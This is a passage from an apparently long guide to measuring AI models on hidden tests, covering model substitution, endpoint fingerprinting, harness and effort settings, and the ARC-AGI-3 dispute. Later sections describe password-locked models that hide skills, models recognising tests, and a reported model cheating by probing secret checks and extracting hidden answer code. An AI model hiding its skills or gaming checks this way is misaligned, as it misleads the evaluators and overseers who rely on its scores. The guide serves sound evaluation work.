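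Anthropic announced the lower effort setting in a message inside the product, but an automated test would probably not have recorded the message. Users of Claude Code could set the effort back to high, but Fortune (2026) reported that customers on the Pro plan could not do so in Cowork or the desktop app. For those customers, a score at medium effort was the correct measure of as-served performance.

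The third case is a deliberate substitution. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that stop it from answering certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the less capable Opus 4.8 answers these requests instead. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a small group of users with some of the safeguards lifted. A Mythos 5 score may therefore be a fair guide to Fable 5's baseline capability but a poor one to the answers its users get.

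The result also depends on how the evaluator reaches the model. Anthropic's apps fall back to Opus automatically, but API customers must request the fallback in every call or they receive a refusal. A hidden biology test could therefore measure Opus 4.8 in the app and produce a series of refusals on the API, with both results labeled "Claude Fable 5". The filters also catch some harmless technical work, and they check files and search results as well as the question, so a document that the harness supplies can trigger a fallback.

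These substitutions are easy to miss in the records. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's API customers, explains that the reply normally contains a marker at the point where Opus takes over. But once a conversation has fallen back, later turns can go straight to Opus without a marker. If a filter interrupts an answer partway through, Opus continues from what Fable had written, so a single answer can contain text from both models. The "usage.iterations" field is the reliable record, because it lists each model that worked on the request.

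The fallback model has changed since the launch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, so "Fable 5 with fallback" referred to a different combination of models in June. Anthropic applies similar filters to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

Some of Fable 5's safeguards were invisible at first. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by frb, reproduces a post from Anthropic's developer account announcing that flagged requests about developing large language models would from then on fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Before that change, an evaluator testing Fable 5's skill at AI research could have triggered these safeguards without any sign of them in the reply.

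### How much a substitution costs

If a share *r* of the questions goes to a substitute, the score is a weighted average:

*Observed score = (1 − r) × intended model's score + r × substitute's score*

Suppose the intended model would score 70% and the substitute 50%. These scores are hypothetical, because Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. In Anthropic's worst hour, the misrouted share *r* was 0.16, so the expected score would be 0.84 × 70 + 0.16 × 50 = 66.8%, a loss of 3.2 points (*r* times the 20-point gap). At the original rate of 0.8%, the loss would be 0.16 points. Neither loss would be noticeable in a single score on a hundred-question test, where the standard error is about five points.

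The calculation assumes that the questions are equally likely to be misrouted, which is often wrong. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. In the extreme case where the first request fixes the server for the whole run, an evaluator has an 84% chance of losing nothing and a 16% chance of losing all 20 points, although the average loss is still 3.2 points. An agent that makes dozens of requests per task is more exposed to sticky routing than a model that answers separate questions.

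Fallback is even less random, because it depends on the subject. Suppose 30 of the 100 questions on a science test are about biology, and the filters catch all 30. If Fable would have scored 70% on them and Opus scores 50%, the fallback lowers the test score by 6 points. If the evaluator hasn't turned on the fallback, all 30 come back as refusals and the score drops by 21 points. Repeating the test with the fallback on would then raise the score by 15 points, though only one line in the request had changed.

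If the log shows which model answered each question, the evaluator can limit the error from substitution. Suppose a substitute answered 16 of the 100 questions, and the intended model got 60 of the other 84 right. The intended model would have scored between 60% and 76% on all 100. If a routing fault caused the substitution, the evaluator can narrow that range by sending the 16 questions again. If a filter caused it, the questions will probably go to the substitute again, so the evaluator needs the developer to lift the filter.

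### The same model on different hosts

Any company can host a model whose weights are public, so an evaluator may find a dozen services offering a model under the same name. When Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, its score on one test ranged from about 80% to below 40% depending on the host. If the model can score 80%, a fault that lowers its score to 40% must affect at least half of the questions, even if every affected answer is wrong. An occasional routing error therefore can't explain the gap between hosts.

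Hosts rarely disclose enough to explain such differences. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI states the numerical precision of each model. It runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq offers the same weights at a precision it doesn't disclose. Hosts of closed models can apply different filters. By default, Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

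Hosts also retire models at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. This can help an evaluator who needs an old model for a comparison, provided that the model behaves the same on both hosts. The evaluator cannot check this after one host has withdrawn the model.

For an open model, it is safest for the evaluator to download the weights and run them on their own machines. If the model is too large for that, the developer's own API is usually a better reference than the cheapest host, and the evaluator should name the host beside the score.

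### Detecting a change from the outside

Evaluators can test for changes by sending the same prompts to an endpoint (the address where a provider offers one model) over time and comparing the answers. The prompts can be public or meaningless, so these checks don't expose any hidden questions. There are four main methods.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from an API with a reference sample, which can come from published weights or from the same API at an earlier date. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected about ten continuations per prompt from each side. A program lines up two continuations of the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. If both sides are the same model, continuations from opposite sides should match about as often as continuations from one side.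 The measure of difference is:

*Distance = average match within the reference + average match within the API sample − 2 × average match between them*

To see how large a distance chance alone would produce, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the distance each time. With the threshold set to give a false alarm 5% of the time, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting, on one attempt, quantized models and models that add a hidden watermark to their text. It did much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but for some swaps within the Llama family it succeeded only about three-quarters of the time.

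In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test, which cost less than a dollar per audit, on 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released, and some differed more than an entirely different model would have.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more sensitive method, which uses the log-probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. It sends the single letter "x" and requests one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These fluctuate between identical requests, so the method averages several readings for each candidate token and tests whether the averages have changed. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, it could detect a single step of extra training on one example. At GPT-4.1's prices, one such request every hour would cost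 $0.14 a year.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities. They monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three were on open models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had no independent record of what had changed, and the two hosts that replied to their enquiries declined to give details.

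*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for APIs that return only text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At temperature zero a model should always pick the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny numerical differences on the server can change which one it picks. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time. To find border inputs, the method sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then sends the best five prompts 50 times each and uses the answers as a reference.

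The researchers scored each method by how often it rated a changed model as more changed than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 50%. Border inputs scored 90% and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest text-only alternative, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, scored 88% and cost $67. The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints on real services for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which said that requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters were redirected to a different model with 14 billion.

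The study found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, but it had chosen inexpensive endpoints, so the share may be different for the leading models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token of the output was not visible. That is a serious limitation for testing models that reason at length before they answer. After a model changes, the old border inputs may also stop working, and the evaluator then has to look for new ones.

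Stability Monitor, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by using the same prompts for every model. To build a fingerprint, it makes 800 short requests and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how far the answers have moved since the first fingerprint. It adds up the evidence from successive checks, so it can eventually detect a shift too small to show in any one of them. In trials on small open models, it caught a change of model family, version, serving software or precision at the next check. It needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

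| Method | Requests to set up a reference | Requests per check | What the endpoint must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About 250 | About 250 | Text |
| Log-probability tracking | About 10 | About 10 | Log-probabilities |
| Border inputs | Usually under 1,500 to find them, then 250 | 15 | Text, with the first token visible |
| Stability Monitor | 800 | 800 | Text |

If the endpoint returns log-probabilities, tracking them is the obvious choice. Border inputs are the cheapest alternative for frequent checks. Stability Monitor makes more sense for an evaluator who follows many models and doesn't want to set up each one separately.

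All four methods have trouble with an endpoint whose behaviour keeps changing. When Leshin and colleagues monitored hosts of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in November 2025, nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra registered as a change, while Moonshot's own endpoint registered none. A host that spreads requests over different machines can produce this pattern without replacing the model. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and treat them differently, although it would risk its reputation if caught.

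### A change in behaviour and a change in capability

None of these methods shows whether the model has become better or worse. A single step of extra training is enough to set off the most sensitive ones but would hardly ever change a test score. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at Parasail, another host, and the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. Chauvin and colleagues found that the text of the tokens at the host Chutes had changed but the probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

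The reverse error, in which capability changes but the fingerprint doesn't, is more dangerous for an evaluator. The letter "x" will never trigger a biology filter, so a fingerprint made from it can't reveal that Fable 5 has started sending more biology questions to Opus. It would also miss a limit on answer length, which doesn't change the first token. A check through the API misses changes in the harness, including all three changes to Claude Code. If only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a check of 15 requests has an 89% chance of including none of them.

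Only questions with right and wrong answers can show whether capability has changed, but running enough of them continuously is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues cite DailyBench, a project that tested five models on a benchmark four times a day for $5 a day, and ended after 40 days because of the cost. Running a fingerprint often, and repeating a fixed set of scored questions only when the fingerprint changes, is much cheaper. Those questions should resemble the hidden test in subject and length, so that they pass through the same filters. The size of any change in their scores helps the evaluator decide whether to repeat the whole test. The evaluator should also run them at the start and end of every test, in case the fingerprint has missed a change.

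### What to log and when to check

Before the test, the evaluator should choose a snapshot name if there is one, set the effort level and other options explicitly, and decide whether to allow fallback. The evaluator should rely on defaults only when measuring as-served performance, and should record them. Taking at least two fingerprints, about a day apart, helps show how much the endpoint varies without any apparent change. If they already differ, another host may be a better choice.

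During the test, the harness should save the full reply to every request, along with these details:

| Detail | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Time of the request | Whether it fell in a period of faults that the provider announces later |
| Host and address | Differences between services that use the same model name |
| Model name requested and name returned | A moved alias or a fallback |
| Record of each model used, where the API provides one | A fallback without a marker in the reply |
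| Effort, temperature and length limit | A changed default |
| Reason the answer ended | A refusal, or an answer that hit the length limit |
| Number of tokens in and out | A sudden fall in the amount of reasoning |
| Version of the harness and full text of its prompts | A change outside the API |

The evaluator should ask the questions in random order, so that a model change partway through doesn't affect only the questions on one subject. The longer the interval between fingerprints, the more answers a change can put in doubt. An evaluator who takes a fingerprint every two hours can date a sudden, easily detected change to within about two hours. At 15 requests per fingerprint, a day-long test would need fewer than 200 extra requests.

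After the last question, the evaluator takes a final fingerprint and compares it with those from before the test. If the system changed during the run, averaging all the answers would combine results from different systems into one score. The evaluator can instead repeat some of the earlier questions on the changed system, which reveals no new questions to the provider. If the results are clearly different, the answers from before and after the change need separate scores. If the original snapshot is still available on an unchanged endpoint, it is better to finish the test there.

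A provider may not explain a problem until weeks after it begins. Anthropic published its account of the 2025 bugs on 17 September, six weeks after the first one appeared, and took about seven weeks to fully explain the first of the Claude Code changes. The provider's changelog and engineering posts are therefore worth checking again a month or two after the test. If the evaluator has recorded the time and host of every request, they can find the answers that a newly disclosed fault may have affected and calculate the score without them.

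## Drawing out a model's best performance on questions nobody may tune to

A complete log records which system answered, but not how well that system could have answered with a better prompt, other tools or more time to reason. To find out, the evaluator runs the questions, reads the failures, changes the harness or the settings, and runs the questions again to see whether the score has gone up. On a public test, this search can continue for months, and anybody can join in.

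Every round of the search makes a hidden test less secret. Each run sends the questions to the developer's servers again, and each engineer who reads the failures learns what is on the test. Some of that knowledge ends up in the prompt. After seeing twenty failures on tax law, almost anyone would add advice about tax law, and the score would then partly measure what the engineer had learned from the questions.

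Repeated attempts also inflate a score, even when nobody reads the test material. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts, and each score has a standard error of five points. If the errors were independent, the best score would average 7.7 points above the true level. The real inflation is smaller because all ten runs use the same questions and share part of their error, but the best score still partly reflects luck. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running a test under different conditions until the number improves.

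The alternative is to run the test once, with whatever setup is available. This protects the questions, but it makes the score a lower bound. Luck and contamination aside, the model can do at least this well, but the result doesn't show how much better it could do. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, has chosen this approach. In its testing policy, it tells developers that its evaluations are not a development tool and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of optimisation based on its feedback. This is a sensible way to protect a test, but it also makes people less likely to notice when the harness suits a model badly.

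Reusing last month's harness can understate a new model's improvement, because the harness was designed around last month's model. The evaluator may have split tasks into small steps because the old model lost track of long tasks, and those steps may now hinder a model that plans well. If the harness understates the old model's ability by 2 points and the new model's by 12, a true gain of 15 points will look like a gain of 5.

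### How far harness and effort move a score

The best-known measurements come from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The harness affected scores more than any other choice in the test setup, and it mattered most for weaker models.

Even the format of the harness's requests can affect a model's score. Most providers accept an older OpenAI format called Chat Completions, so an evaluator testing many models will naturally use it for all of them, but it may not support everything that a developer's own interface does. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that its newer Responses API improved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, which tests how agents deal with simulated customers.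 Both companies were describing their own products, and the MiniMax figure is so large that an evaluator should check it before relying on it, which takes little effort.

The effort setting can matter more than the harness. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest settings, IT之家 reports, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. Its best score is 58, so it must score about 35 at low effort, a point below Claude Haiku 5.5 from the same company. A buyer who saw only the low-effort score would have no reason to pay for Opus. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gains 29 points and GPT-6.1 Sol gains 20. On the previous version of the index, they gained only 20 and 10, so an evaluator can't assume that the effect of effort on one test will hold on another.

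Raising a model's effort setting doesn't always improve its score. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the evaluation firm Vals.ai tested Claude Opus 5 on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark. The score rose from 76.7% at low effort to 82% at medium and 89.8% at high, then fell to 88.3% and 88.4% at the two settings above high. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the scores show no further improvement.

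On AA-Briefcase, the hidden test of long office projects, the same model kept improving up to the highest setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports Elo ratings of 1606, 1693 and 1720 for the top three settings, in ascending order. Elo ratings come from comparing models in pairs, and by the usual formula the highest setting would beat the third highest about 66% of the time and the second highest about 54% of the time. An evaluator who stopped at "high" because of the Vibe Code Bench results would have underrated Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase.

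A setting also has to reach the model. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on Amazon's Bedrock through the gateway OpenRouter, the model performed the same at all three effort levels because Bedrock wasn't receiving the setting correctly. Answers normally use more tokens at higher effort, so a flat token count may mean the setting isn't getting through.

### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

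In 2026, OpenAI and ARC Prize publicly disagreed about how much of a low score on ARC-AGI-3 was due to the harness. The test is a collection of puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing models through APIs, and 55 more that only a few partners see.

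The scoring rewards models for using few actions. On each level, a program divides the number of actions a fairly good human player needed by the number the model used, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human earns a quarter of the marks. In official runs, a model has to stop once it has used five times as many actions as the human. Anything that makes a model forget what it has learned about a game therefore lowers its score substantially.

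All models get the same short prompt and no tools. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard, and Claude Opus 5 then set a record of 30.2%. Five days after the Opus result, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers had looked at Sol's games and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. This left Sol with its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI turned on two features of its API: retained reasoning, which keeps the private reasoning from one turn to the next, and compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

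The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol with Sol's official 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. Neither comparison is fair, because OpenAI used the public games and the official leaderboard uses the semi-private ones. On the same games, the two settings raised Sol's score by 25 points, or by a factor of about 2.9. A 25-point gain on the semi-private games would put Sol at about 33%, above Opus 5, but a 2.9-fold gain would put it at about 22%, below Opus 5. OpenAI's experiment can't show which estimate is right, and OpenAI didn't give Opus 5 the same help.

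OpenAI argues that a test should run a model the way its developer trained it and sells it. OpenAI trained Sol to work with its earlier reasoning in view, and keeps that reasoning in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. A test that removes it measures how the model copes with a handicap that customers don't face. Both settings existed before OpenAI took up the benchmark, and any API customer can use them. OpenAI says other public benchmarks have also produced surprisingly low scores because a generic harness dropped the model's reasoning. It has a commercial interest, since its post advises developers to use the Responses API, but the gain on identical games is hard to dismiss.

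ARC Prize argues that a harness can hide how much of the work people have done for the model. Before launch, it hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The harness had supplied a strategy that happened to fit the first game. ARC Prize wants to know how a model copes with something nobody has prepared it for, as a person has to on a first visit to the testing centre. Giving every model the same minimal interface also lets ARC Prize compare companies without judging whose extra features are legitimate.

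François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general-purpose settings that are open to all API users. He admitted that this creates "a potential parity issue", because companies offer different settings, but thought it acceptable if the tester reports the settings and the cost. The paper had partly anticipated this problem, predicting that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would move behind the developers' APIs, as step-by-step reasoning had. A tester who then removes them is testing an older design rather than the current product without help.

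When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize ran it both ways on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own memory features, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at every effort setting:

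| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap (points) | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
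| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at max to more than 80 at low. Raising effort from low to max adds 45 points in the Standard harness, while all six Provider Adapter scores lie within about 3 points of each other, partly because they are so close to 100%. Astra scored higher with its memory intact and no extra reasoning than at max effort without its memory. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so "none" may have beaten "low" in the Standard harness by chance, but chance can't explain the gap between the harnesses.

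These results support OpenAI on one point. An evaluator who wanted Astra's baseline capability and ran only the Standard harness at max would have missed at least 36 points. Those points were on hidden games, so OpenAI can't have earned them by fitting its settings to the public ones. But the results don't support the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which also appeared in TNW's launch coverage until the site corrected it. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, and it can be measured only because ARC Prize insisted on a common harness.

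ARC Prize now publishes both scores under separate labels. Readers also need to know which games each score covers. The third-to-last row in the table below comes from *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* by Strands Agents, whose developers gave Opus 5 a command line and a log of every move. Over 25 games, the agent wrote 734 scripts to help it play.

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
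| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Official | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | Strands Agents, with tools | 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

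Strands Agents compared its result with the official 30.16% to measure what the harness adds. But the two scores cover different games, and a near-perfect score on the public games is weak evidence of general ability. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The Strands code is public, so others can at least check that it doesn't do this.

Developers can also do some of the elicitation during training, without seeing a hidden question. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, unlike its earlier models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's record 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 was statistically level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated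 the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. If he is right, part of Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score reflects practice at this kind of puzzle, which keeping the individual games secret did not prevent.

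### Skills that a model hides

Harness and effort settings can bring out a skill that a model is ready to use. To find out whether elicitation also works on a model that conceals a skill, researchers have trained models to conceal one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt (2024) fine-tuned language models to perform a task well if the prompt contained a password and badly if it didn't. The researchers could use the password to see what each model could really do, and so measure how much of the skill each technique recovered without it.

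Simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do, so the study concentrated on fine-tuning, which proved effective at recovering hidden skills. Fine-tuning could also release skills it didn't target, including those behind a different password. When the researchers had no worked examples to train on but could mark the model's attempts, reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, still often worked. But these methods may fail when nobody can supply good demonstrations, which is likely when a model is better than the people testing it.

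For a hidden test, the most useful result is that fine-tuning on one skill can also bring out another. This suggests that an evaluator can fine-tune a model on other questions and leave the hidden ones alone. A large jump on the hidden test after a little training on different material would suggest that the model already had the skill. But researchers had used a fairly simple method to train these models to hide their skills, and skills hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out. Fine-tuning also requires either the model's weights or a provider that offers it as a service, and that provider would receive the training questions.

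Extra training can also teach a model something new, which would no longer be elicitation. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) offers a way to judge how close a model already was to having a skill. A soft prompt is a string of numbers that takes the place of words at the start of the input. A program adjusts the numbers until the model performs the task, without changing the model's weights. If a short soft prompt and a little adjustment are enough, the model could almost do the task already. The researchers found very large differences between tasks, and in one experiment a soft prompt partly undid a model's earlier fine-tuning. They worked at a small scale, and the results can depend heavily on the training settings. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so most evaluators of commercial models would have to ask the developer to run it.

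A model might also do badly on purpose because it recognises a test. Keeping the questions secret stops the model from recognising them from its training data, but a hidden test usually still looks like a test because the task is unusually tidy, the computer has no internet connection, and the prompt may insist on an exact answer format. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, saw substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol and found it reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR could see this because OpenAI gave it the model's raw reasoning, which customers don't normally get.

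This is evidence that a current model can think about being tested, but not that it held back, and no measurement here shows that hiding questions makes deliberate underperformance less likely. As a partial check, an evaluator can take questions it is willing to expose and present a random half as exam questions and the rest as ordinary work requests. If the model does clearly better on the work requests, the appearance of a test is lowering its score. If there is no difference, the appearance of a test may not affect the model, or the model may have recognised both halves as tests. METR thinks that a conventional evaluation before release can't settle whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, and that settling this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

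### When the model cheats

The clearest problem METR found with Sol was cheating, which tended to raise its score. That score is an estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to find out what was in the secret checks. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

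The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest reading is at least 23 times the lowest, even though the model, harness and answers are the same. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary test. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions honestly and correctly, cheats on 10 and fails 30. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure, about 67% if the evaluator leaves those questions out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon is much more sensitive because it depends on the few very long tasks where the model starts to fail. Leaving out Sol's cheating removed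 all the data on several of those tasks.

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published account. METR says this review concerned confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. Still, the evidence for its judgment about Sol is less independent than the word "external" suggests.

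Counting cheating as failure is the best default for measuring baseline capability, since it credits only work the model did within the rules. It also adds to the elicitation shortfall, because a model that took a short cut might have been able to solve the task honestly. The evaluator can check by closing the loophole and rerunning the task on the same endpoint, which exposes no new question. Someone assessing cyber risk may care about the short cuts themselves, but these are better reported separately.

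METR also believes that the prompt and the wording of the task affect how often a model cheats. If so, a search for the highest score could easily select for cheating. An instruction to pass the checks by any means might score highest because it encourages the model to attack the checks. The evaluator therefore has to set the rule on cheating before the search begins and inspect transcripts throughout. Outsiders can't read the transcripts of a hidden test, so they need to know the rule, the number of attempts it affected, and preferably the score under all three treatments.

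### Searching on other questions

Most of these difficulties become manageable if the evaluator searches on a development set, a separate group of questions written to the same specification. An evaluator with 150 questions might choose 50 at random for development and keep the other 100 hidden. Engineers can read the 50, and the evaluator should assume that developers will end up with them. Epoch AI warns that adapting a harness to each model can turn into tuning to the benchmark itself. With a development set, only the 50 development questions can be tuned to in this way.

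Random selection matters because without it, an evaluator may not be able to tell whether a harness failed to transfer or the hidden questions were simply harder. The public games of ARC-AGI-3 are a poor development set by design, since they leave out many of the mechanics in the private games. It is also unclear which group is harder. The paper calls the public games materially easier, while ARC Prize's current policy calls them harder and accepts a gap of up to 15 points between the two scores as good agreement. In the official harness, Sol did better on the public games, which fits the paper's claim.

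Every model should then get the same elicitation budget, stated in advance. It might be two working days, up to twelve configurations and $2,000 in API charges. The budget needs more than one unit, because a spending limit favours cheap models and a token limit favours terse ones. Higher effort doesn't always cost more, as Astra's costs in the Standard harness show, presumably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves. A cap also has to hold in practice. ARC Prize's current policy limits a semi-private run to $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs in September cost more than $17,000.

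Evaluators should try the developer's recommended settings early in every search if the settings pass Chollet's test, meaning that the developer didn't create them for this benchmark and any customer can use them. OpenAI gave METR a Codex setup guide intended for outside assessors. An evaluator can ask every developer for a similar guide and record which developers supply one, because a model whose developer helps will probably get a better harness for the same budget.

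The next step is to plot the score against effort, with one curve for the model's effort setting and another for the number of configurations tried. If a curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the model could probably do better. A flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. In the Standard harness, Astra gained only 3.4 points from xhigh to max effort, but changing the harness added another 36. A search should therefore include a few very different configurations, particularly in how they handle memory and tools, before testing changes to prompt wording.

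A stopping rule keeps the evaluator from continuing with a favourite model and giving up early on the others. With 50 development questions, each question is worth two points, so small differences between configurations mean very little. A workable rule is to stop when three configurations in a row have failed to raise the best score by at least four points, or when the budget runs out. An invented search might go like this:

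| Configuration | Development score | Raises the best score by four points? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, default effort | 52% | Starting point |
| Developer's recommended memory settings | 60% | Yes |
| The same, at the highest effort | 66% | Yes |
| The same, with a code interpreter | 68% | No |
| The same, with a reworded prompt | 66% | No |
| The same, with a longer answer limit | 64% | No |

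The evaluator stops after the sixth configuration and keeps the third, because the code interpreter added only two points, which is one question. The evaluator then runs the hidden test for the first time, once in the standard harness and once in the chosen configuration, and changes nothing after seeing the results.

Suppose a model scores 50% on the hidden test with the standard setup and 62% with the best configuration found. Both scores belong in the report, with the settings, the cost and the number of configurations tried. The standard score shows how the model does under the same conditions as other models, and the best-found score is the better estimate of baseline capability. The search recovered 12 points of the elicitation shortfall, and the size of the rest is unknown. The gain on the development set was 14 points, so nearly all of it carried over to the hidden test. If the hidden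 score had risen by only 2 points, the configuration would most likely have been overfitted to the 50 development questions.

Evaluators who report the best score they found must also state whether customers can buy the configuration that produced it. TNW reports that OpenAI changed Sol's published score on ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5% after Astra's launch, and that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. That figure may be a reasonable estimate of what the model can do, but it would mislead a buyer.

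For each new model, the evaluator repeats the search with the same budget and stopping rule. The search should start again from the standard harness, though it can include the configuration that worked best for the previous model. The evaluator can reuse the development questions several times, but newer models may have been trained on them. If a model has learned the answers, it will score well in any configuration, and the evaluator will need new questions to tell a good prompt from a bad one.

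## How many questions and runs a hidden test needs

On a test of a hundred questions, luck can easily move a score by five points. A longer test would reduce that error, but hidden questions are expensive to write and check, and a leak can make them worthless. An evaluator who has 300 questions may therefore prefer to use only 100 at a time.

Tests made of long tasks are especially small. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 short factual questions for AA-Omniscience, but only 132 tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, 91 for AA-Briefcase and 40 for the hard subset of CritPt, a set of science problems.

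### The error in a single score

If a model gets a fraction *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its score is:

*Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

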